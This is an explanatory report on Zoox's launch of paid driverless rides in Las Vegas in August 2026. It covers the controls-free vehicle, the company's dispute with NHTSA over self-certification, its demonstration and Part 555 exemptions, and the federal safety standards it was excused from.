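# Zoox's first paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas, August 2026

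## The vehicle, the company and the permissions a fare requires

On 10 August 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began charging passengers for rides in Las Vegas. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and Insurance Journal reported the launch as a first for the United States in *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). Americans had already been paying for driverless rides for several years, but in ordinary cars that still had those controls.

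The missing controls caused much of the legal difficulty before the first paid ride. Federal safety rules were written for cars with human drivers, so a company that leaves out the driver's equipment needs a permission that other robotaxi companies don't.

### The vehicle

The Zoox robotaxi is a symmetrical electric vehicle that seats four passengers on two benches facing each other. It can travel in either direction, so it can leave a kerb the way it came without turning round. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a guide for police and fire crews, lists it as 3.63 metres long, 1.77 metres wide and 1.95 metres high, with a weight of 2,650 kilograms. It is about as long as a small city car but much heavier. A lithium-ion battery sits under each bench, and either one can power the whole vehicle if the other develops a minor fault.

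Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025) advertises a top speed of 75 mph in either direction, up to 16 hours on a single charge, four-wheel steering and a turning circle of 8.4 metres. The doors slide apart like a subway car's and open only on the safer side of the street, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*. A refreshed version that appeared in June 2026 keeps the basic layout but has softer seats, a sharper passenger screen and better two-way audio near the doors, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*.

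The vehicle has a sensor pod at each of its four corners. According to The Robot Report, each pod has a 270-degree field of view and contains cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat. Zoox also uses radar. If the blind quarter of each pod faces the vehicle's own body, at least two pods cover every point around the vehicle, so losing one does not leave a blind side. Zoox claims a sensor range of more than 150 metres in all directions. The sensors send their data to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving.

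Passengers get a touchscreen for the music, the air conditioning and the route, but nobody on board can steer or brake. The vehicle has no dashboard or steering wheel to hold airbags, so Zoox put them in the roof and the seats. Amazon, which owns Zoox, describes the result as equivalent to five-star crash protection in all four seats, but this is not a government rating.

The design makes a stuck vehicle harder to move. An employee can climb into an ordinary robotaxi and drive it away. Fortune (2024) reported that Aicha Evans, Zoox's chief executive, told a conference in 2024 that a Zoox vehicle would need a tow if remote help failed, though she called such cases very rare. Zoox's staff on the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake, so the tow crew has to put wheel skates under all four tyres and winch the vehicle onto a flatbed.

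In an August 2025 letter, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, allowed Zoox to drive its vehicles by remote control for recovery, repositioning and other short jobs in the field (NHTSA, 2025). The agency did not allow Zoox to use remote driving to carry passengers around town.

Zoox's remote staff normally give advice. The company described their role in a letter of 3 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had opened an inquiry into remote assistance at seven companies in February, according to his office. Markey's office published the letter in one file with other companies' replies, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

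According to Zoox, the ADS sends a request when it needs more information. An employee called a "TeleGuidance tactician" then looks at the sensor data and the ADS's planned movement, and may suggest a path. The ADS checks whether it can follow the suggestion safely, and keeps control throughout. If the connection drops, the vehicle can still pull over by itself. All the tacticians work in the United States, whereas Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told Markey that some of its remote staff are abroad.

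Zoox's remote staff do not drive the vehicles, but NHTSA's 2025 conditions required them to do more than wait for questions. A trained assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over.

### The company

Zoox was founded in 2014. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company describes developing the vehicle, the automated driving system and the ride service together, and keeping every vehicle in its own fleet. It also handles maintenance, routing and customer support. Most of its rivals have divided this work among partners. Doing the work itself gives Zoox more control and, if the business succeeds, a larger share of the profit, but it also means Zoox has to get many more things right.

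Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 for $1.2 billion. Jesse Levinson, a Zoox co-founder and its chief technology officer, told Axios that Amazon "would not have bought us if we didn't have the vehicle." He expects the company to spend "double-digit billions" to expand. Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about these remarks, so this account of the purchase comes only from Zoox's side.

Zoox has operated in Las Vegas since 2019, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Fully driverless taxis now on Las Vegas public roads*, and its purpose-built vehicle first drove on the city's public roads in June 2023. At first, the vehicle carried employees on a one-mile loop around the company's offices at up to 35 mph.

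Zoox builds its vehicles in Hayward, California, near San Francisco. Its first series-production plant opened there in June 2025 and covers 220,000 square feet (about 20,000 square metres), according to Just Auto. Zoox says the plant can build 10,000 vehicles a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Zoox was still far from that rate when the fares began, having built a little more than 100 vehicles in all.

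### Who has to agree before a passenger pays

A paid robotaxi ride needs approval from more than one authority. Federal law governs the vehicle, state law governs driverless operation and carrying passengers for money, and airports control access to their kerbs.

New US vehicles must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a set of numbered rules on equipment and crash protection. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can challenge a certification afterwards. A company may not make for sale, sell or introduce into interstate commerce a vehicle that does not meet the standards. Because the ban covers more than sales, Zoox could not avoid it by keeping all its vehicles instead of selling them.

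NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), lists portions of eight federal safety standards that the vehicle does not meet. The notice explains that Zoox left out the brake pedal required by FMVSS No. 135 because it designed the vehicle never to have a human driver. Several of the standards concern equipment that helps a driver see out, such as windscreen wipers, defrosters and mirrors.

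Zoox had originally read the standards differently and certified the vehicle as compliant. In its 2025 request, Zoox defended that reading as reasonable but acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a vehicle with no driver had to have hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

The company's frustration is understandable, since a vehicle with cameras on every corner and no driver has no use for a mirror. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison has said that autonomous vehicles don't really need mirrors, wipers or steering wheels, and that nobody who wrote standards in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s foresaw cars that drive themselves (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*). But an outdated rule still applies until the agency changes it or grants an exemption.

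NHTSA granted Zoox two exemptions. The demonstration exemption of August 2025 let the company carry passengers on public roads but not charge them. The commercial exemption, which took effect on 31 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), allows paid service.

The FMVSS regulate a vehicle's equipment but do not test how well it drives itself, so a vehicle can meet all of them and still drive badly. No federal performance standards exist for automated driving, and developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) pointed out. NHTSA has begun work on the first such standards with a three-year, $5 million research consortium.

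Each state sets its own rules for driverless operation. Nevada allows vehicles of every level of automation on its public roads if the company meets the requirements for a compliance certificate. Before it could charge passengers, Zoox also needed an autonomous vehicle network company permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), the state body that licenses companies carrying paying passengers.

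California also regulates driving and passenger service separately. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles handles driving, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) handles passenger service, and Zoox still lacked the deployment permits it needed from both when the federal exemption arrived.

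The federal exemption did not override any of these state powers. On 30 July 2026, the day NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox said it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nevada was ready for paid rides within days but California was not, so Zoox charged its first fares in Las Vegas rather than in its home state.

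A robotaxi with every permit may still drive only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company has designed it or in which a regulator allows it to drive. In September 2025, Zoox's domain for Las Vegas included driving by day and night, and in moderate rain and light fog, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. It excluded heavy rain, snow, winds above 25 mph and roads hidden under puddles, sand or large quantities of leaves.

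NHTSA had imposed nearly the same list as binding conditions in its letter the month before. The domain was therefore a legal limit as well as an engineering one, and the advertised top speed of 75 mph had little relevance to actual rides in the city.

A vehicle that needs no human driver but works only within certain limits is level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. A level 5 vehicle could drive itself anywhere.

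Airports decide which commercial vehicles may pick up passengers at their terminals, and on what terms, so a robotaxi company needs an airport's permission as well as the state's to operate there. Zoox began serving Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas on 3 September 2026, more than three weeks after its first paid rides in the city. It was the company's first airport service, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

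### Why Waymo needed no federal exemption

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was providing about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities in August 2026, according to Axios, and its robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles. It had reached that size without asking NHTSA for the kind of permission Zoox needed.

Waymo does not face this federal obstacle because it fits its own automated driving system to cars it buys from Jaguar, Geely and Hyundai. These cars keep their steering wheels, brake pedals and mirrors, so they can meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards even with the driver's seat empty. The standard on brakes requires a pedal but does not require anyone to press it. Like Zoox, Waymo still needs state permission to run without a driver and to charge passengers.

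Conventional controls are also useful before launch. Waymo drove millions of miles with people supervising from behind the wheel before it removed them. Nobody can supervise a Zoox robotaxi that way because it has no steering wheel. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design, told Axios that the company had to rely more on simulation and data analysis than on "just driving a lot of miles". However, Zoox has also fitted the robotaxi's sensor pods to conventional test cars.

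The exemptions Zoox needed for a vehicle without a brake pedal also gave NHTSA more say in the company's daily operations than it has in Waymo's. Under the demonstration exemption, the agency decided which roads the vehicles could use and in what weather, and it required a monthly report on events such as unplanned ADS shutdowns and sudden braking. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, and the agency can investigate it and press for recalls, but Waymo has no exemption to which NHTSA could attach such conditions.

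This difference between the two companies may not last. NHTSA has proposed changes to the standards on brakes and on windscreen wiping and defrosting, and it plans to revise those on mirrors and lighting. After these revisions, exemptions for individual vehicles may no longer be necessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Until then, Zoox's paid service depends on a permission that expires on 31 July 2028.

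## Passengers but no fares, 2022 to July 2026

Zoox gave the public free rides around Las Vegas for eleven months before it began charging fares. The company had received federal permission for even these rides only after a three-year dispute with NHTSA. The dispute began in 2022, when Zoox declared that its vehicle already met every applicable federal standard.

### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

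Zoox certified the vehicle on 30 June 2022 and announced it in July. It could have applied for an exemption instead, but exemptions limit how many vehicles a company may put on the road, and NHTSA had never granted one for an autonomous passenger vehicle. Levinson told Reuters that Zoox had spent extra time and resources on "a vehicle that doesn't require exemptions", according to GDN Online's version of the story. He said this would let the company "control our own destiny" and deploy its vehicles at scale.

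NHTSA had already rejected a central part of this plan. In a December 2020 notice, the agency took the position that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle with no brake pedal to the relevant clause of FMVSS No. 135. Zoox disagreed in a public comment a month later. The company therefore had good reason to expect an objection when it certified the vehicle.

The objection came on 6 September 2022 in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a demand for information that Zoox had to answer under oath. The order contained 20 requests, and failing to answer them fully could cost the company up to $24,423 a day. Some requests show how badly the old rules fitted the new vehicle. Federal regulations define a driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, so NHTSA asked who or what Zoox considered the driver. It asked how the company had decided which end of a two-way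 vehicle was the front. It also asked about windscreen wipers, and quoted a Zoox post on Twitter: "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue."

In its reply of 7 November, Zoox (2022) told NHTSA that it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car. It argued that because the statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, NHTSA should require a result, such as a short enough stopping distance, and let the manufacturer choose the parts. Zoox added that NHTSA had long read old rules flexibly when new technology arrived. In 1999, for instance, the agency accepted a hybrid car whose start/stop system broke the literal wording of a rule about starting the engine in gear, because the car still met the rule's purpose.

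Zoox also said it had tested against 20 standards using NHTSA's published procedures exactly as written, and against four more with minor adjustments. For another three, it had devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Both sides relied on the notice of December 2020. Zoox quoted a passage that allows a manufacturer acting in good faith to certify a vehicle even if NHTSA cannot run its exact test on it. NHTSA cited the passage about brake pedals. The two passages are compatible, which was bad for Zoox, because testing the brakes another way does not make up for a missing pedal. The 1999 letter was also a weaker precedent than it looked, because NHTSA itself had chosen the flexible reading in that case and had declined to do so for brake pedals.

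### The investigation

In early 2023, while the certification still stood, Zoox used it to obtain a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to drive the robotaxi on public roads, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut*.

NHTSA opened a formal investigation soon afterwards, and its file, AQ23001, supports a date of March 2023. The summary that opened the file, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), gives an opening date of 3 March and was signed electronically on 6 March, the Monday on which NHTSA made the investigation public. Shepardson also reported for Reuters that month that the agency was opening it. Carrier Management (2025) dates the investigation to 2022, but that was the year of the Special Order, which came six months before the investigation opened.

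NHTSA wanted to know how Zoox had reached its conclusion, and in particular how far the company had relied on tests it had devised itself or on its own decisions that certain standards did not apply. The inquiry covered one vehicle when it opened and 64 when it closed.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox building in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. In December the agency sent Zoox a report of apparent noncompliance with eight standards. NHTSA had changed its rules in 2022 to allow vehicles without a steering wheel, so the missing steering wheel was not one of the problems.

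The Washington Post obtained the report, which NHTSA did not publish, from California regulators through a public records request. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the Post's article as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). Most of the findings concerned equipment that only a human driver would use, but the inspectors also found that the windscreen was not made of the required type of glass, which could endanger passengers in a collision. Michael Brooks, who heads the Center for Auto Safety, called this "a big screwup" and wondered what other problems only crash tests would reveal. In the statement the Post quoted, Zoox defended the absence of mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal but did not mention the glass.

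Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later." This is partly fair, since NHTSA's view of brake pedals was public well before Zoox certified the vehicle. But Zoox had told the agency in the spring of 2022 that it was going to certify, and had invited officials to its offices to see the vehicle.

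Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law in New York, said the findings did not mean the vehicle was inherently unsafe and did not show how well it drove. He was more worried about the state permits. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley did not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that it was aware of the ongoing review. Nevada's DMV took no action.

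On 5 June 2025, Zoox asked NHTSA for an exemption "in order to resolve this matter." Zoox still thought the agency could have solved the problem by reinterpreting its rules, but acknowledged that NHTSA considered an exemption the only way. The company made the request on the understanding that it could keep its existing robotaxis on the road in the meantime, and it expected the exemption to end the investigation.

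NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025. It closed the case the same day because the vehicles now had an exemption, and did not decide whether the original certification had been lawful. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), describes Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" for having certified its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption. Zoox said it was excited to "put these discussions behind us", according to The American Bazaar.

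### The demonstration exemption

Federal law allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations. The agency had traditionally used this power for imports, and between 2016 and 2024 it exempted 347 foreign-built automated vehicles. In April 2025 it opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States. On 6 August, after a decision that took two months, it announced Zoox's exemption as the first for a US-built vehicle.

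NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption in a letter with 28 conditions. The exemption covered only the vehicles on an attached list, so Zoox had to ask again for any other vehicle it built, even one of the same model. The company had requested the exemption for vehicles of model years 2024 and 2026. NHTSA did not exempt certain 2023 vehicles that had been part of the investigation, and Zoox had already stopped using them on public roads.

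At first Zoox could operate no more than 50 vehicles at once. To have this limit lifted, it had to report on a full month of driving, supply performance data for August and meet NHTSA to discuss the results.

The letter ruled out "revenue-generating fares". Zoox had already promised in its request to take no revenue from fares paid through its app. It had also argued in a footnote that the law did not expressly forbid commercial activity under this kind of exemption, and had cited a January 2025 proposal in which NHTSA recognised that it could allow some. The ban therefore seems to have been a condition that NHTSA chose and Zoox accepted, rather than a requirement of the statute.

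NHTSA made the ban broader than Zoox had. It covered delivery subscriptions and charges hidden in the price of delivered goods, so Amazon could not have used the vehicles to carry parcels and recovered the cost that way. There is no sign that Amazon wanted to, and Levinson said later in 2025 that the instruction to focus on moving people came "from the very top" at the company.

The demonstration exemption ran for one year, to 4 August 2026. Zoox had to prove within 15 days of its end that it had exported the vehicles, destroyed them or arranged to keep them off public roads. NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the exemption earlier. The commercial exemption took effect four days before the demonstration exemption was due to expire.

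Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with the FMVSS. It also had to post notices of the exemption from the standards inside and outside each vehicle, and tell members of the public about the exemption before they got in.

Zoox had also made the same claim of compliance in writing, and had to correct it. In a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, Zoox (2025) recalled telling the commission on 19 December 2024 that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards". NHTSA issued its inspection report that same month. The statement was true in the narrow sense that Zoox had certified the vehicle, but it didn't mention that NHTSA doubted the certification. On 14 August 2025, ten days after the exemption, Zoox told the commission that the vehicle's status had changed. It also renewed its request to be excused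 from inspecting equipment the vehicle doesn't have, including wipers, mirrors and, because it is electric, an exhaust.

The conditions also barred children under eight and required anyone under 18 to ride with an adult. The vehicles could use only approved roads in San Francisco, Foster City (where Zoox has its headquarters) and Clark County (which includes Las Vegas). They had to keep to roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less in San Francisco and 45 mph or less in Clark County. Zoox had to report any crash or injury to NHTSA within one business day. It had five business days to report less serious events, such as when a vehicle was stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed help to continue.

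### Free rides in Las Vegas

Zoox first carried its own employees in Las Vegas, then their friends and families, and then a small group of invited riders for a few weeks. On 10 September 2025 it opened the service to anyone with its app. Insurance Journal reported that it was the first public service in the United States to use a purpose-built robotaxi with no driver controls.

Passengers could not choose any address they liked. They could travel only between five stops on or near the Strip, the city's main row of casinos and hotels:

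- Resorts World, a casino resort at the northern end
- AREA15, an entertainment complex
- Topgolf, a golf and entertainment venue behind the MGM Grand
- New York-New York, a casino hotel
- Luxor, another casino hotel, towards the southern end

The longest trip was about three miles, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Levinson told the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service*, 2025) that this was "the very first version" of the service, and that Zoox would add stops until it worked much like Uber or Lyft.

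A Zoox spokesperson said the company had about 50 vehicles across Las Vegas and San Francisco, most of them in Nevada (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*). That was also the most NHTSA would let Zoox operate at once until the company had completed its first month of reports.

Zoox placed staff at some of the stops to help with pickups and drop-offs, and at Resorts World and AREA15 it set up dedicated areas with what it called a concierge, according to The Robot Report. Passengers matched the number plate with the one in the app and pressed a button to open the doors. The vehicle did not move until they had fastened their seat belts and pressed "start ride".

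The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi* gives a columnist's account of several early trips. The vehicle kept pace with traffic and drove smoothly, without the jerky movements the columnist had noticed in other autonomous vehicles. It used part of the Strip from Resorts World to Topgolf, but took a less obvious route back, crossing the Strip and going through the Luxor car park to reach a quieter parallel street. The wait averaged about 15 minutes over four rides, a small sample from one journalist. This was tolerable for a free novelty, but rather long for a trip of three miles at most.

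The Associated Press described the free rides as a way to promote the service for at least the first few months, and noted that Amazon could easily afford them. Mathews reported that Zoox did not yet have regulatory approval to charge. Zoox may well have welcomed the publicity, but the demonstration exemption did not allow it to charge fares. Nevada had not approved fares either, as Asian Journal's *Zoox launches free, fully driverless robotaxi rides on the Las Vegas Strip* reported at the time.

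The number of stops grew slowly at first. By December 2025 Zoox had agreements to serve T-Mobile Arena and the Sphere during 2026, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. On 24 March 2026 Zoox announced that it had more than doubled its Las Vegas locations, adding the Las Vegas Convention Center and most of the major hotels along the Strip, according to CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026). Zoox also began limited trips to events at the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena. Electrek reported that these were for employees at first and that Zoox planned to open them to the public later in the spring.

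The service was now much more useful to visitors, who could ride from a hotel to a conference as well as between attractions. But passengers still had to start and finish at places on Zoox's list, and Zoox still could not charge them.

### San Francisco, Austin and Miami

Zoox opened a waitlist for San Francisco on the same day as the Las Vegas launch. By early December 2025 it was slowly giving free rides to people on the list. The service first covered the SoMa, Mission and Design District neighbourhoods, according to ArcaMax.

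In March 2026 Zoox announced that it would quadruple its San Francisco service area to include the Marina, North Beach, Chinatown, Pacific Heights and the Embarcadero. Transport Topics reported that more than 500,000 people had joined the company's waitlist by then. Joining was free, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of how many people would pay.

Austin and Miami came next, but on a much smaller scale. In the same March announcement, Zoox said it would begin driving the robotaxis on public roads in both cities, with rides for employees and their families and friends, according to Insurance Journal's *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion* (2026). The Austin area included downtown, East and West Sixth Street, Riverside and the Rainey Street district, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Zoox had mentioned both cities in its June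 2025 request to NHTSA, but the roads approved in the August letter were all in California and Nevada, so it would have needed further permission to start in Austin or Miami.

In August 2026 Axios counted riders across four cities. That is correct if employees' friends and relatives are included, but slightly misleading, because the general public could use the vehicles in only two of them. At the end of July, Smart Cities Dive still listed Miami and Austin as the next places to open, and Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) described free public rides only in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

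### The date for fares moves

Zoox had planned to start charging by the end of 2025. When Mathews asked about the plan as the free service opened that September, the company would no longer commit to it. A spokesperson said paid rides would follow "upon receiving regulatory approval." Approval by the end of the year was already unlikely, because Zoox had applied for the commercial exemption only on 22 August, less than three weeks before the launch.

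At a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 8 December 2025, Levinson gave early 2026 as the next target for paid rides in Las Vegas and said paid rides in the Bay Area would follow later in 2026. Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* that both dates depended on federal and state approvals. Levinson also told the audience that Zoox would not earn enough to matter to Amazon for several more years.

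This date was optimistic too. After Zoox applied, NHTSA asked for more information about the vehicle, its automated driving system and its operations, and Zoox sent answers in January 2026. The agency then had to seek public comments before it could decide. It did so on 11 March in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), with a deadline of 10 April. NHTSA had not yet decided on the merits, so by mid-March Zoox could no longer start charging fares in early 2026.

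Zoox and Uber announced on the same day that Uber's customers would be able to book Zoox vehicles in Las Vegas that summer. They did not say whether those customers would pay, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026). It would have been hard for them to commit either way while the application was still open.

NHTSA announced the commercial exemption on 30 July 2026, just over eleven months after Zoox applied. Zoox now said paid rides would start in Las Vegas in August and that other cities would follow as it met each state's requirements, according to Quartz (2026). On 5 August, it said the Las Vegas rides would start the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

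Zoox said each time that it was waiting for regulators, and the federal timetable supports this. But the company also started late, applying for permission to charge only after it had spent three years defending its certification. An earlier application might not have succeeded, since NHTSA had no record of approving such vehicles, and the certification did let Zoox test on public roads from 2023. Even so, Levinson had chosen the certification route in 2022 to avoid depending on exemptions, and Zoox still ended up waiting for one in 2026, when it was already carrying passengers.

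## The federal exemption of July 2026

Zoox was waiting for a Part 555 exemption, named after the part of the federal regulations that governs it. The exemption lets a manufacturer build and commercially use vehicles that do not meet certain safety standards, for a limited time and in limited numbers. NHTSA had never granted one for a passenger vehicle with an automated driving system and no manual controls, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Baker Donelson.

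### From petition to grant

Zoox filed its petition on 22 August 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption. In June 2025, NHTSA had told manufacturers in a letter that it needed to change the Part 555 process, which dated from a time when vehicles were conventional. The process was too slow for ADS developers and poorly suited to overseeing a driverless fleet. According to Baker Donelson, the agency promised faster decisions, clearer instructions for applicants and, where appropriate, terms that would let it keep supervising exempted vehicles.

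Zoox asked for a two-year exemption covering no more than 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. On 25 September, NHTSA (2025) published a notice that it had received the petition. The agency had reached no conclusion on the merits and would invite public comments only when it had enough information to consider them.

That took more than five months. Zoox answered the agency's questions on 15 January 2026. On 28 January it added an owner's manual, an airbag label, a rescue sheet and training material for first responders, according to the document list in the official record of the grant (NHTSA, 2026).

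At a forum on 10 March, the day before the request for comments appeared, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy called the petition a "major milestone" towards commercial deployment of new kinds of automated vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026). By the summer, NHTSA's public file on the petition held 120 comments. Supporters included the R Street Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets and limited government, and the American Council of the Blind (2026), which campaigns for accessible transport. The main transport union federation opposed the petition.

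Reports differ on the date of the decision. Reuters, in a story republished by Carrier Management, said Zoox won approval on Wednesday 29 July. NHTSA announced the approval on Thursday 30 July, and the exemption took effect on Friday 31 July, when the 14-page notice appeared in the Federal Register.

### The equal-safety test

Federal law gives NHTSA four grounds for granting this kind of exemption. For any of them, the agency must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the vehicle safety law. Zoox applied under section 555.6(d) of the regulations, which required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied.

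Under this test, NHTSA compares one whole vehicle with another. The word "overall" therefore helped Zoox, because it lets a manufacturer offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another.

Some comments described a different test. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), the union federation that opposed the petition, wrote that the vehicle's technology had to be at least as safe as the standard. MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, cited the ground for developing new safety features, under which NHTSA compares a new feature with the standard from which the manufacturer wants relief. Zoox would have found it harder to qualify if it had needed to pass that comparison for all eight standards.

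The 555.6(d) test is about sales, but Zoox has no plans to sell any vehicles. NHTSA dealt with this by finding that the standards would prevent Zoox from "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying" a vehicle of equal safety. The agency granted the exemption on the condition that Zoox not sell any of the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the Zoox systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

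The main limit of the test is that comparing the Zoox with a compliant car cannot establish how well the ADS drives, because the standards do not cover driving. The application described what the ADS could do, and NHTSA asked follow-up questions about it, but the agency had no federal performance standard to measure the answers against.

A draft bill that a House committee released in May 2026 takes a more direct approach, but it covers commercial vehicles under the federal motor carrier rules. Manufacturers would have to document a "safety case" that an ADS-equipped vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, including how the system recognises the edge of its operational design domain and responds to vulnerable road users. Baker Donelson likens this to NHTSA's reasoning in the Zoox case, though the resemblance is only partial because section 555.6(d) compares vehicles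 and does not mention drivers. Work on the subject in Congress appeared to have stalled.

Morrison expects NHTSA to develop the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Zoox's exemption expires almost six months earlier. The research consortium that is supposed to inform the standards has a three-year programme, so it could still be working after both dates.

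### The eight standards

NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, and the other parts still apply. Zoox asked the agency to keep some of its application confidential, so the docket contains redacted versions. The company had described its main safety features in its 2022 reply to NHTSA's Special Order (Zoox, 2022), but the public copy of that reply also omits most of the detailed answers.

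Standard No. 103 requires a system to defrost and defog the windscreen, and No. 104 requires power-driven wipers and a washer. Both are meant to keep the glass clear for a human driver, but the Zoox is driven by an ADS, which relies on sensors instead.

Rain and dirt are still a problem, because they can cover a sensor as easily as a windscreen. Zoox acknowledged in a Twitter post, which NHTSA quoted in the Special Order, that its sensors "must be clear of water and debris to function." The wiper standard has no test for clean sensors, and the exemption does not add one. NHTSA therefore has to manage the risk by restricting the weather in which the vehicles operate.

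No. 111 requires mirrors that show objects at their natural size and a camera image of the area behind the vehicle for a driver who is reversing. The Zoox has plenty of cameras but no driver to look at a mirror or screen, and it has no permanent rear because either end can lead. Zoox's substitute seems strong, because the sensors cover both ends all the time, while a driver has to remember to look. However, a standard about mirrors and screens cannot establish whether the software recognises a small child behind the vehicle and stops.

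Standard No. 108 sets rules for lamps, reflectors and some of their controls. In 2022 NHTSA asked Zoox about a clause requiring the turn signal to cancel itself when the steering wheel turns back, and to have a manual control. A vehicle with no steering wheel cannot literally meet the first requirement, so the ADS has to switch the signals on and off. The exemption probably covers this clause. It may also cover others that depend on which end is the front, since a vehicle must show white headlamps at the front and red tail lamps at the rear.

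Standard No. 135 sets performance tests for brakes and requires a foot control to operate them. The Zoox has no brake pedal. Its ADS applies the brakes electronically, so a pedal would not shorten its stopping distance. Zoox says that the independent braking and active suspension shorten stopping distances, and that backup systems let the vehicle continue safely if certain parts fail.

In its 2022 reply, Zoox cited NHTSA's January 2016 interpretation of another standard, No. 114, which required the brake "to be depressed". The agency had accepted that the vehicle could apply the brake itself, without a driver's foot. But NHTSA was unwilling to read No. 135 the same way, so Zoox needed an exemption.

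No. 205 specifies which types of glazing a manufacturer may use in each part of a vehicle. It is meant partly to give the driver a clear view and partly to reduce injuries when glass breaks or someone hits it. In 2024 NHTSA's inspectors found that the Zoox windscreen was not of the required type. Zoox's argument that its vehicle needs no driver's equipment may justify a missing mirror, but it does not cover the windscreen, because passengers still need protection from glass.

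The exemptions from the last two standards probably apply to narrow provisions rather than to crash protection in general. No. 201 is about protecting occupants who strike the interior, and No. 208, "Occupant crash protection", covers seat belts and airbags. NHTSA plans to revise the two standards' provisions on sun visors and warning labels, and one of the documents Zoox submitted in January was an airbag label. In an ordinary car, the airbag warning goes on the sun visor, so a vehicle with no driver's seat and no visors would have to put it somewhere else.

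NHTSA had also amended its occupant protection rules in 2022 to suit vehicles without manual controls, so Zoox is less likely to have needed relief from the central requirements. The company replaced the usual front airbags with a horseshoe-shaped airbag that it says protects every rider in the cabin.

NHTSA has proposed or announced changes to seven of these eight standards, but not to No. 205, which covers glazing. Zoox could still need an exemption for its windscreen after the rules on mirrors, wipers and pedals change, unless the agency also revises No. 205 or the company fits different glass.

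### The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year

NHTSA allowed Zoox up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in all, the number in the headline of Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox had requested the limit for each 12-month period, so it probably cannot carry any unused allowance from the first year into the second. Some reports are easy to misread as giving 2,500 as the total. Insurance Journal, for instance, wrote in March 2026 that the company was seeking to deploy "up to 2,500" robotaxis.

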